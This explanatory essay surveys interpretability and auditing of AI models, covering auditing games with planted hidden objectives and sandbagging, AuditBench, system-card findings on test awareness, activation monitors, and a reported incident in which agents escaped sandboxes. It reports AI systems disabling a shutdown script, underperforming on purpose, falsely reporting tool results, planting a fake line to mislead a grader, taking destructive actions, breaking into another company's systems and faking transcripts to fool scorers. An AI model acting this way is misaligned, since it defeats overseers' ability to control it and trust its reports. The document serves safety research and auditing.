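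Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, so training that costs $1 million for an ordinary model would cost $100 million to $1 billion for a weight-sparse one. Gao and colleagues expect better techniques to reduce the computing power needed, but they think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

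A less demanding option is to train a sparse model as a guide to an existing one. The researchers built "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark from double to single and translated that change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. They suggest training such a sparse model for a narrow but important area, such as deception, and using the result in a safety case. The results are preliminary. An auditor would also have to show that the sparse model matched the original on rare inputs, so the problem of completeness remains.

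### Why two leading teams changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says that the team's and others' progress towards that goal had been disappointing. Methods that break activations into features still left large, persistent errors, and self-repair made causal interventions hard to interpret.

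The models had also become harder to explain. A model needs to run only once to answer the question about Dallas, while an agent like the hospital's runs thousands of times on one job, picks tokens partly at random, calls tools and reads the results. An explanation of why it wrote a particular line of code might have to cover all of this.

Meanwhile, simpler methods were producing results. Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in its existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda points out that sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better than this subtraction.

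In another case, the DeepMind team could explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The team once assumed that methods using a model's internals were inherently more rigorous, but no longer believes this.

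The team now tests methods on tasks with a measurable result, such as extracting a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. It accepts that full reverse-engineering might still work with enough time, and calls this approach "one bet among several". The examples are good evidence that partial understanding is useful, but they are less helpful to a certifier who wants to rule something out. Subtracting a pattern revealed that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved when it was less aware that it was being tested, but could not have shown that no other misbehaviour remained.

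Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team's main long-term aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking the model into components and describing how they interact. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had found a complete account difficult to achieve, but translating activations into text, as the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do, was proving practical. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, although Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

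The change also reflects new demands. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so Anthropic needs other ways to notice what a model is doing. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Their question is much narrower than a certifier's because they already know which behaviour to explain.

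### The case for continuing

Other researchers still pursue full explanation. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse-engineering models. Gao compares the simpler methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values. This can mislead the programmer, whereas using a debugger, which shows the program's state at every step, may quickly reveal that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks full understanding would be especially valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be scheming.

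Gao also argues that a complete explanation would stay useful for longer. If nobody understands why a safety method works, nobody can predict when a new model will make it fail. Gao thinks the research is progressing, too. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. The sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. As Gao partly concedes, the comparison somewhat favors the new work, because the researchers trained these models to be readable. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Such a model might reveal patterns that recur in larger ones.

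One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable, because a capable model contains far more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind. Unlimited time to answer one question at a time doesn't solve this, because to be certain of any answer, the person must still show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The hospital, for example, would need proof that nothing outside the circuits for writing code could switch on a backdoor. The objection seems right about certainty, but a certificate gives a level of confidence, which a more complete explanation could still raise.

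Another reader thought ambitious methods might be harder to evade, because developers who understood the mechanism behind a problem might be able to fix its cause instead of training the model until a warning signal disappears.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* makes the most optimistic recent argument. It revisits the superposition hypothesis behind sparse autoencoders and argues that networks were never as tangled as researchers believed. Cammarata helped find the image-model circuit that first illustrated the hypothesis, and now thinks the team misread it. Ordinary improvements to that model's design, with no change in its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99% to 100%.

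Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the exact figures depend on what counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. testingthewaters finds the work promising but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

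If it does, auditors could study a model's own neurons, without a replacement model and its errors. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine. In a model with a million poles, 20,000 to 40,000 (2% to 4%) would remain unexplained. A backdoor might use only a few of them, or an unusual combination of neurons that each have a harmless function.

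## How often do inspectors find defects that were planted?

Methods that explain only part of a model may still find most of its defects. To measure how many they find, researchers need models whose defects they already know. In an auditing game, a red team trains a defect into a model and a blue team, which doesn't know what the defect is, tries to find it. Researchers call the altered model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

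When testers know which models have planted defects, they can count both kinds of error. An inspector's sensitivity is the share of defective models it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound models it wrongly flags. A certifier needs both numbers, because an inspector that flags every model has perfect sensitivity. Estimating them well also requires many models. If an inspector catches one of two defective models, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 90%, it would have to catch 29 out of 29, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

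### One hidden objective, audited three times

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Its target, which Lindsey and colleagues also studied, was the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that recommended chocolate to score higher with its automatic graders, or "reward models". According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One of these, an aversion to telling users to see a doctor, was less harmless than the preference for chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor won by finding the motive behind the model's odd habits.

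*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the planted defect. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had no access to the training data. This comparison can't show how much the tools contributed by themselves, because the teams also differed in their access to the data. Anthropic later explained that the tools had worked by helping auditors trace the strange behaviour back to the training data.

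A human team can play a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often fixated on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%. The researchers had developed the agents on the same model they used to test them, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

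These agents needed both the interpretability tools and the data search to win, but the two overlapped. The agents succeeded when the sparse autoencoder had learned its features from the target model's own training data, including the invented documents, and failed when it had been trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that the autoencoder was mostly an elaborate way of searching for the incriminating documents.

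In May 2026, Anthropic tested whether an agent could find a model's planted motive without access to the model's training data. The researchers trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text only. Anthropic reports that the agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs with the natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when the agent had other interpretability tools.

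In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe during ordinary conversation, then read explanations of the model's activations during that answer. In those explanations, it found the cause of the habit, described as a known bias of reward models. The tool that produced the explanations did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

This is the best evidence so far that internal inspection can expose a motive without the training data, but the researchers had help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. They read activations from a layer where earlier work had found features for the graders' biases, and a later layer would not have revealed the motive. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained traces of the invented study, and it may have partly recalled the study instead of reading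 it from the activations. An auditor could copy a real model in the same way.

Searching the training data worked well when agents looked in the right place. Agents that could search only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched there. Inspectors of a real model might find no such documents, because the data responsible could be extremely rare or the problem might not come from any specific data.

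If each run has a 15% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. But the auditor would then have to tell one or two correct reports from eight or nine wrong ones. The game's only target had a known defect, so the game did not measure how often an agent would report a hidden motive in a model that had none.

### Models that underperform on purpose

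*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include sound models. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, scored below their real ability on some tests. The red team could prove this because a secret trigger in the input restored their performance. The other three had no such defect, though two had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team of three or four people had the models' weights, transcripts of their tests, and a weaker model known to be sound.

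In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing. It caught Oak, missed Cedar and flagged all three sound models, each with at least 90% confidence. Its report named Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. One of the false alarms, Yew, was a copy of the trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a more capable model and read Yew's ordinary mistakes as deliberate. The stated confidence was probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded firm verdicts.

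In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It now caught Cedar and cleared one sound model, but it missed Oak, which it had caught in the first phase, so it judged two of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two underperformers in each phase, while the number of sound models it wrongly flagged fell from all three to two.

The researchers examined ten methods. They studied some of these, including sparse autoencoders, only after they knew the answers, which makes success easier.

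| Method | What the auditor does | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Reads test answers for suspicious mistakes | Missed Cedar and made sound models look guilty |
| Prompting | Tries many instructions and looks for a jump in the score | Misleading, because sound models also improved |
| User persona attacks | Has the model write the user's messages, hoping it reveals something | Underperformers gave themselves away no more often than sound models |
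| Deception probes | Scores activations for dishonesty | Right about Cedar, but with false alarms elsewhere |
| Sandbagging probes | Uses probes trained on instructed underperformance | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing | Adds random noise to the weights and checks whether scores rise | A weak signal that also appeared in models performing normally |
| Sparse autoencoders | Looks for suspicious features | Some suggestive features, but probably not enough to rule out false alarms |
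| Training on the same test | Trains on one correct answer and tests again | Restored both underperformers, with some false alarms |
| Training on other tests | Trains on a different task and looks for a general improvement | Worked on Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not on Oak |
| Anti-refusal training | Trains the model to stop refusing requests | Brought out no hidden ability |

The probes were the most accurate method in the first phase, but the team rejected their results. Cedar was the only model with high deception scores on many tests and at two different layers. But the team could not tell whether the probes detected deception or something else, and it had seen them respond to double negatives. On Oak, the probes failed a basic check because their scores did not rise when the team instructed the model to underperform. The team sensibly ignored the Oak scores, but it had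 no equally good way to tell when the probes' scores were correct.

Training on one correct answer worked best. The team ran out of time to try it on a set of cybersecurity challenges, the one test where Oak underperformed. The researchers later found that it raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. The secret trigger raised the score by only 13 points, so the gain from training can greatly exaggerate how much a model was holding back. Baobab, a sound model, also gained 10 points on a set of science questions.

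Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. Removing it would be enough for some certificates. To test the claim that the hospital's agent cannot attack the patient-records system, a certifier could train a copy on one example of a similar attack and measure what the copy can do, without having to determine whether the original was deliberately underperforming. But the method requires a correct example of the task in question, and it gives no information about hidden objectives.

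### AuditBench

Neither game had enough models to estimate sensitivity reliably. Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set, AuditBench, from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or presenting hardcoded test answers as a complete solution to an impossible programming problem. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a milder or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. They made one model for each combination.

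The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so these figures measure sensitivity under generous rules and give no false-alarm rate.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text, without the usual conversation format. This tool did not use the target's internal workings. With two similar tools, the agent succeeded in 53.2% and 51.6% of runs.

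The best tool did especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, succeeding 86.6% of the time on those with the milder training against confession. This is probably because continuing plain text resembles what those models did in training, so they repeat what the documents said about them. As in the first hidden-objectives audit, much of the success seems to have come from the training data, though here the agent recovered that data through the model's outputs.

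The five tools that used internals raised the average success rate on this group from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. This was partly because models then admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads.

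Tools for inspecting internals made a large difference in some cases. The agent found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two text-only tools each reached 15. None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave Anthropic researchers only praise. The agent found that behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs by having the model write the user's messages, because the model repeatedly wrote as users who worked at Anthropic.

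### Good evidence, badly used

A tool that produces good evidence does not necessarily make the agent more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". One reason they give is that agents often neglect a tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion without the second model's help, the agent never used it. Another reason is that a noisy tool can distract an agent from questions that would have worked.

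Third, it is hard to get from a clue to the right hypothesis. For the model that hardcoded test answers, the sparse autoencoder surfaced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The connection would be obvious to someone who already knew about the hardcoding, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it.

Some of this gap may close as agents improve, and current agents are far more capable than Haiku 4.5. But the human blue team in the sandbagging game had a similar problem when it overruled its probes. A certifier therefore has to measure how well the whole audit performs, including the people or agents who interpret the results, rather than rely on a probe's score on labelled examples.

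In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) show how much it matters who interprets an audit's results. They trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by disabling a safety monitor they had been asked to repair, but did not train them to hide it. An automated agent then held about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and with two sound ones. A human auditor used the results to classify all five correctly within two hours.

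The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report. The auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The auditor examined only the models' behaviour, so inspecting internals is unnecessary for a defect that a model doesn't try to hide. The auditor could still have missed a model that recognised the test and behaved well, a case that Treutlein and colleagues leave to future work.

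### Do planted defects resemble natural ones?

Success rates on planted defects are useful to a certifier only if real defects are about as hard to find. They may not be, because researchers usually plant a defect with brief, narrow training after the rest of the model is finished. Such training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's activations. A defect that developed gradually over months of ordinary training could be more widely spread and harder to see.

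Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted defects in 61 small models using seven training techniques. When they mixed the planted examples into a model's normal later training, which is closer to how a real defect might arise, the resulting model was often harder to interpret than one trained with the standard method. The differences between techniques remained large after they adjusted for how strongly each model showed the planted behaviour. A tool's success rate therefore depends heavily on how the red team trained the model.

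Planting can also damage a model in ways that make inspection harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. On a test of conversation, these models achieved 85.7% of the original model's score. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a gentler training method. They also gave an agent the logit lens, a simple way of reading words from activations. The more general ability a model regained, the more the logit lens helped the agent work out the rule.

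The same pattern appeared in 19 models built to the recipes of Szablewski and colleagues. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. But planting a behaviour by training on documents left traces of it in the model's activations on unrelated text, which would make some inspection tools look better than they are. We therefore can't correct published success rates by simply lowering them all.

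Researchers can reduce the damage by blending the altered weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁.

Here W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the model with the planted behaviour, and q is between 0 and 1. The behaviour and the damage to the model are both greatest at q = 1 and absent at q = 0, so the aim is to find a value in between that keeps the behaviour and most of the model's ability. Wang and colleagues used this method to build models with biases that a medical AI might plausibly pick up by itself, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women or recommending lower doses for Asian patients. A hospital would learn more from an audit of these models than from an audit of a model whose planted behaviour involves chocolate.

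A planted defect may also be weaker than its label suggests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B. The screened models appear to be the smaller versions that Sheshadri and colleagues released alongside their main set, and all the models in the main set showed their behaviour more than the original Llama. Still, when a model rarely misbehaves, an auditor's failure to find the defect is less serious than the score implies.

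However, a planted defect is a realistic stand-in for one that somebody inserts on purpose. If the hospital is worried that a dishonest developer trained its agent to add backdoors, a red team that trains a model to do so reproduces the threat almost exactly. Taylor and colleagues make this point about their own models, and add that an accidental defect could be easier to find, because nobody would have designed it to fool an auditor. A model that underperforms strategically without having been trained to might also have to reason about when and how to do it, and a monitor could read that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues' models didn't need to reason about it, because training had made the behaviour automatic.

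That reflex may also have made the probes less effective, because a probe for deception has less to detect if the model has no concept of itself as underperforming. But a real model with a goal of its own might resist the retraining that worked well on Cedar and Oak. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

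Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which kind a future model will resemble. The training method greatly affects the results. The tool that succeeded 86.6% of the time on one group of AuditBench models was at most 2.1 percentage points better than ordinary chat on the hardest group. The average success rate across all tools on that group was 22.2%. A certifier who did not know which group the hospital's agent resembled could not safely assume a success rate above 22.2%.

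## What has internal inspection found in models about to be released?

Nobody knows in advance which defects a new model has, so its inspectors can't calculate their sensitivity as they can in an auditing game. Their findings still show what inspection contributes to a real assessment. The most detailed accounts are in Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

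Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, did suspiciously well in tests of misaligned behaviour. One test used 100 "honeypot" prompts, which give the model a chance to do something wrong without being caught, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct while nobody is logging its actions. The model never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that it might be in a test.

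Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers measured the effect of this suspicion. They picked 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent it. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences in activations between paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They pushed the activations away from one direction at a time, at every token. They chose the strength by trial and error, because a weak push changes nothing and a very strong one produces gibberish.

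| Test | How often unmodified Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Its misaligned actions | Misaligned actions with awareness suppressed | Misaligned actions by the older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 5% for most directions, 8–9% at most | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

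All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. As a control, the researchers pushed against ten random features. This had a smaller effect on mentions of tests and produced no misaligned actions, so merely disturbing the model was not enough to make it misbehave. They could not rule out that some of the 14 directions mixed the idea of a test with the idea of good behaviour. In one example, the altered model deleted incriminating files without any reasoning about it, which could mean that the push had damaged its reasoning.

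If the honeypots were a random sample of such situations, 100 clean results would put the failure rate below about 3%. But the model misbehaved on 8% or 9% of them when one direction was suppressed, so the clean results seem to have depended partly on its suspicion that it was being tested. Those figures don't estimate its failure rate in real use either, because they are the worst of 14 results and suppressing the direction may put the model in a state that no ordinary input would produce.

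The researchers concluded that the model's behaviour had improved during training partly because it recognised tests, but also for other reasons. They called for more realistic tests and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of assessments before release. Anthropic still judged that the model was very likely "one of the most trustworthy systems yet released".

Anthropic's staff did this work, and an outsider could not repeat it without the model's weights. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, which tested the model's behaviour, told Anthropic it could not rule out that the low rates of deception were partly due to the model's awareness of being tested. Apollo could not suppress that awareness to measure its effect. Other researchers can use the method on models they control. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project at MATS, a research training programme, on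 models trained to act differently in evaluations.

### From a Russian reply to faulty training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt from a distressed person drinking vodka at 3 a.m. It still replied in Russian when researchers changed the vodka to champagne, which suggests that the mention of vodka wasn't what triggered the switch.

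Researchers then used a natural language autoencoder to turn the model's activations into text. (Anthropic called an early version of the tool an "activation oracle" in the Opus 4.6 system card.) The prompt began "Mom is sleeping in the next room", and the resulting text already mentioned Russian at the word "next". A few words later, it described broken English, probably translated from Russian. A sparse-autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next".

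The researchers repeated this on five conversations, each switching to a different language. Each time, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. This check was important because the tool often invents details.

The model seemed fixated on guessing the user's "real" language from very slight clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some of its training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to make this guess. They later found training data that matched this description.

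This is the most convincing of the four cases from Opus 4.6, because the explanation led to a prediction that could have failed and that the researchers could check without trusting the tool. Anyone could see the fault in the Russian reply without inspecting the model, but inspection led to the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report whether Anthropic then repaired the data. An outside auditor would need both the activations and the training data to repeat the investigation.

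### A wrong report without a plan to deceive

Anthropic's automated tests also caught Opus 4.6 misreporting the results of its tools. In one test, the model had to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491.

Features related to deception were active in the model, which suggested that it might be lying. An attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to an answer, indicated that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. When it wrote its report, it drew on both its own answer and the tool's, but its own had more influence. The deception features became active only after it had written the wrong number, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned it.

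An alarm based only on deception features would have been misleading here. The explanation is relevant to a claim about hidden objectives, but it doesn't lower the rate of false reports, so it would not make the model much safer for the hospital. If the hospital's coding agent reports that a dosage check passed when it failed, a patient could get the wrong dose whatever the agent intended.

Inspection also helped explain a suspicious refusal. Opus 4.6 refused a user's request to make safety tests harder for models to recognise, saying that this would defeat the tests. Anthropic suspected that this reason was a cover story, because more realistic tests are better. But features for harmful requests had become active while the model was still reading the prompt, and the researchers saw no new signs of concealment when it gave its reason. They concluded that the model really had taken the request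 to be harmful. The lack of such signs is weaker evidence than the active features, since the autoencoder might have no feature for this kind of excuse.

### Awareness that the model did not mention

Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 had. But *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's warning that the model could often recognise a test without mentioning it. An auditor who relied on the model's text would have thought that test recognition was becoming less of a problem.

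To measure unstated awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and generated an explanation of the activation at each one. They counted a response as showing awareness if any explanation referred to a test. Of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal coding work, 2 met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing tests. The share of responses that met it was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

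The researchers tested the measure by checking whether it moved as expected, because nobody can directly observe what the model believed. It rose when they pushed the activations towards awareness of a test and fell when they pushed them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the drops were small enough to be chance.

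The measure can miss many cases in which the model suspects a test. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, it detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in its own text. If only 20 of a response's 5,000 tokens carry the thought, a sample of 50 tokens has a 1 − 0.996⁵⁰ chance of including one, or about 18%. A score of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

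Apollo Research, an outside tester, got access to early versions of the same model on 24 and 26 January 2026. It found no flagrant misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo said in the system card that its testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic released the model anyway. A certifier with the power to withhold a certificate could have asked for the further experiments that Apollo thought necessary.

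### Unwritten reasoning in the Mythos models

During the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a training transcript in which the model was told not to use macros, a type of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Explanations of the model's activations described this line as a trick to mislead the grader, but its written reasoning didn't mention any such trick.

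A careful reader of the code could have caught the false line, so inspection added only a motive. But the tool can produce plausible but false motives. The experiment with "reward" and "penalty" on Opus 4.6 showed that the tool can detect reasoning about rewards, but not that it did so correctly for Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report whether Anthropic changed the model's training as a result.

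This case matters to the hospital because its agent could write "security_check_passed=True" in code it had never checked. An engineer who knew that models sometimes do this could run the check themselves, without inspecting any activations.

Anthropic has since made inspection a regular part of its system cards. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's activations indicated it knew these actions were wrong. Behavioural tests had revealed the actions, but inspection made simple ignorance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that awareness of tests had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly.

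The November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (the same model with different safeguards) uses internal inspection to score transcripts from an automated audit. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then rates it from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the tools link the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

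This number is more useful than a count of how often the model mentions tests, but it still leaves out the size of the effect, which cheema wanted Anthropic to report. An outsider, peralice (2026), measured one such effect using only prompts in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but anyone with access to the models can repeat it.

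None of these accounts describes a release that inspection stopped or delayed. Events outside Anthropic's planned tests have had a clearer effect on its official view of risk. In September 2026, in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

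OpenAI also assesses how well its models can be monitored, but it does so through their written reasoning, as in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Its embedded assessments could lead to outsiders inspecting its models' internal workings, because one participant, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability.

### Monitors on models in use

Inspection can continue after release, with a monitor that reads activations while the model works, but the amount of computation it needs then matters much more. At about 500 tokens per explanation, a natural language autoencoder would generate 5 million tokens to explain the activation at each token of a 10,000-token job. A linear probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation, and the model has already computed those numbers.

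*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) describes probes designed to detect people using Gemini for cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of the model. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. A probe that averages its scores across tokens, for example, dilutes the signal in a long text. If 50 suspicious tokens each score 1 and all the others score 0, the average is 0.5 in a text of 100 tokens but only 0.0005 in a text of 100,000. Probes that respond to the highest scores avoid this problem. Pairing a probe with a language model that reads the text also gave high accuracy with little computation.

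These probes are meant to detect misuse by people, which is easier than detecting a hidden objective because Google can collect or write examples of requests for help with hacking and label them correctly. Good results at detecting misuse are therefore little evidence for the hospital that probes can detect a hidden objective.

Anthropic has used sparse-autoencoder features to monitor training. For Opus 4.6, one group of test-related features activated for genuine reasons in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement-learning transcripts. These activations identified training tasks that the model represented as suspicious, including one with an empty database and one that asked for a proof of a false statement. Developers can fix such tasks before the model learns to treat odd situations as tests.

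Anthropic now also monitors models in use, with tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey considers these tools too unreliable, so far, to be the main defence. An unreliable monitor can still add protection if it catches attacks that the other monitors miss. For example, if a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20% of attacks, one that reads activations misses 50%, and their failures are independent, together they would miss 10%. If the second monitor missed every attack that the first one missed, the two together would still miss 20%.

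A certifier would therefore want to test the monitors together, including against a model that tries to evade them. AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) described the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outsiders working inside a developer check six claims about its monitors, including that the monitors cover all internal uses of its models and would detect an agent running without permission. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot of such an evaluation with OpenAI. If the pilot goes well, certifiers could have more reason to rely on a company's description of its monitors.

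### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had the contents of a message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

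The investigators do not appear to have used the model's internals. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". OpenAI's 51-page report didn't contain them either. Henry builds probes, so he has a stake in the subject, and a word search can't prove that nobody looked. But METR wrote that it could not query the main model involved, a research model not intended for the public, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't either.

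This meant the investigators had to rely on text the agents had tried to manipulate. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes. All the fakes it found were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

Neither activation reading nor OpenAI's current system for monitoring chains of thought was in use at the time. OpenAI says the monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, so the agents' written reasoning would apparently have been enough to raise the alarm. Activations might have helped more with explaining afterwards why the agents did it, although Henry concedes that the tools for reading such long episodes are still immature.

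Anthropic uses its interpretability team for such questions. The team has helped investigate Claude's attacks on real systems and an incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic again has the best access to evidence about its own product.

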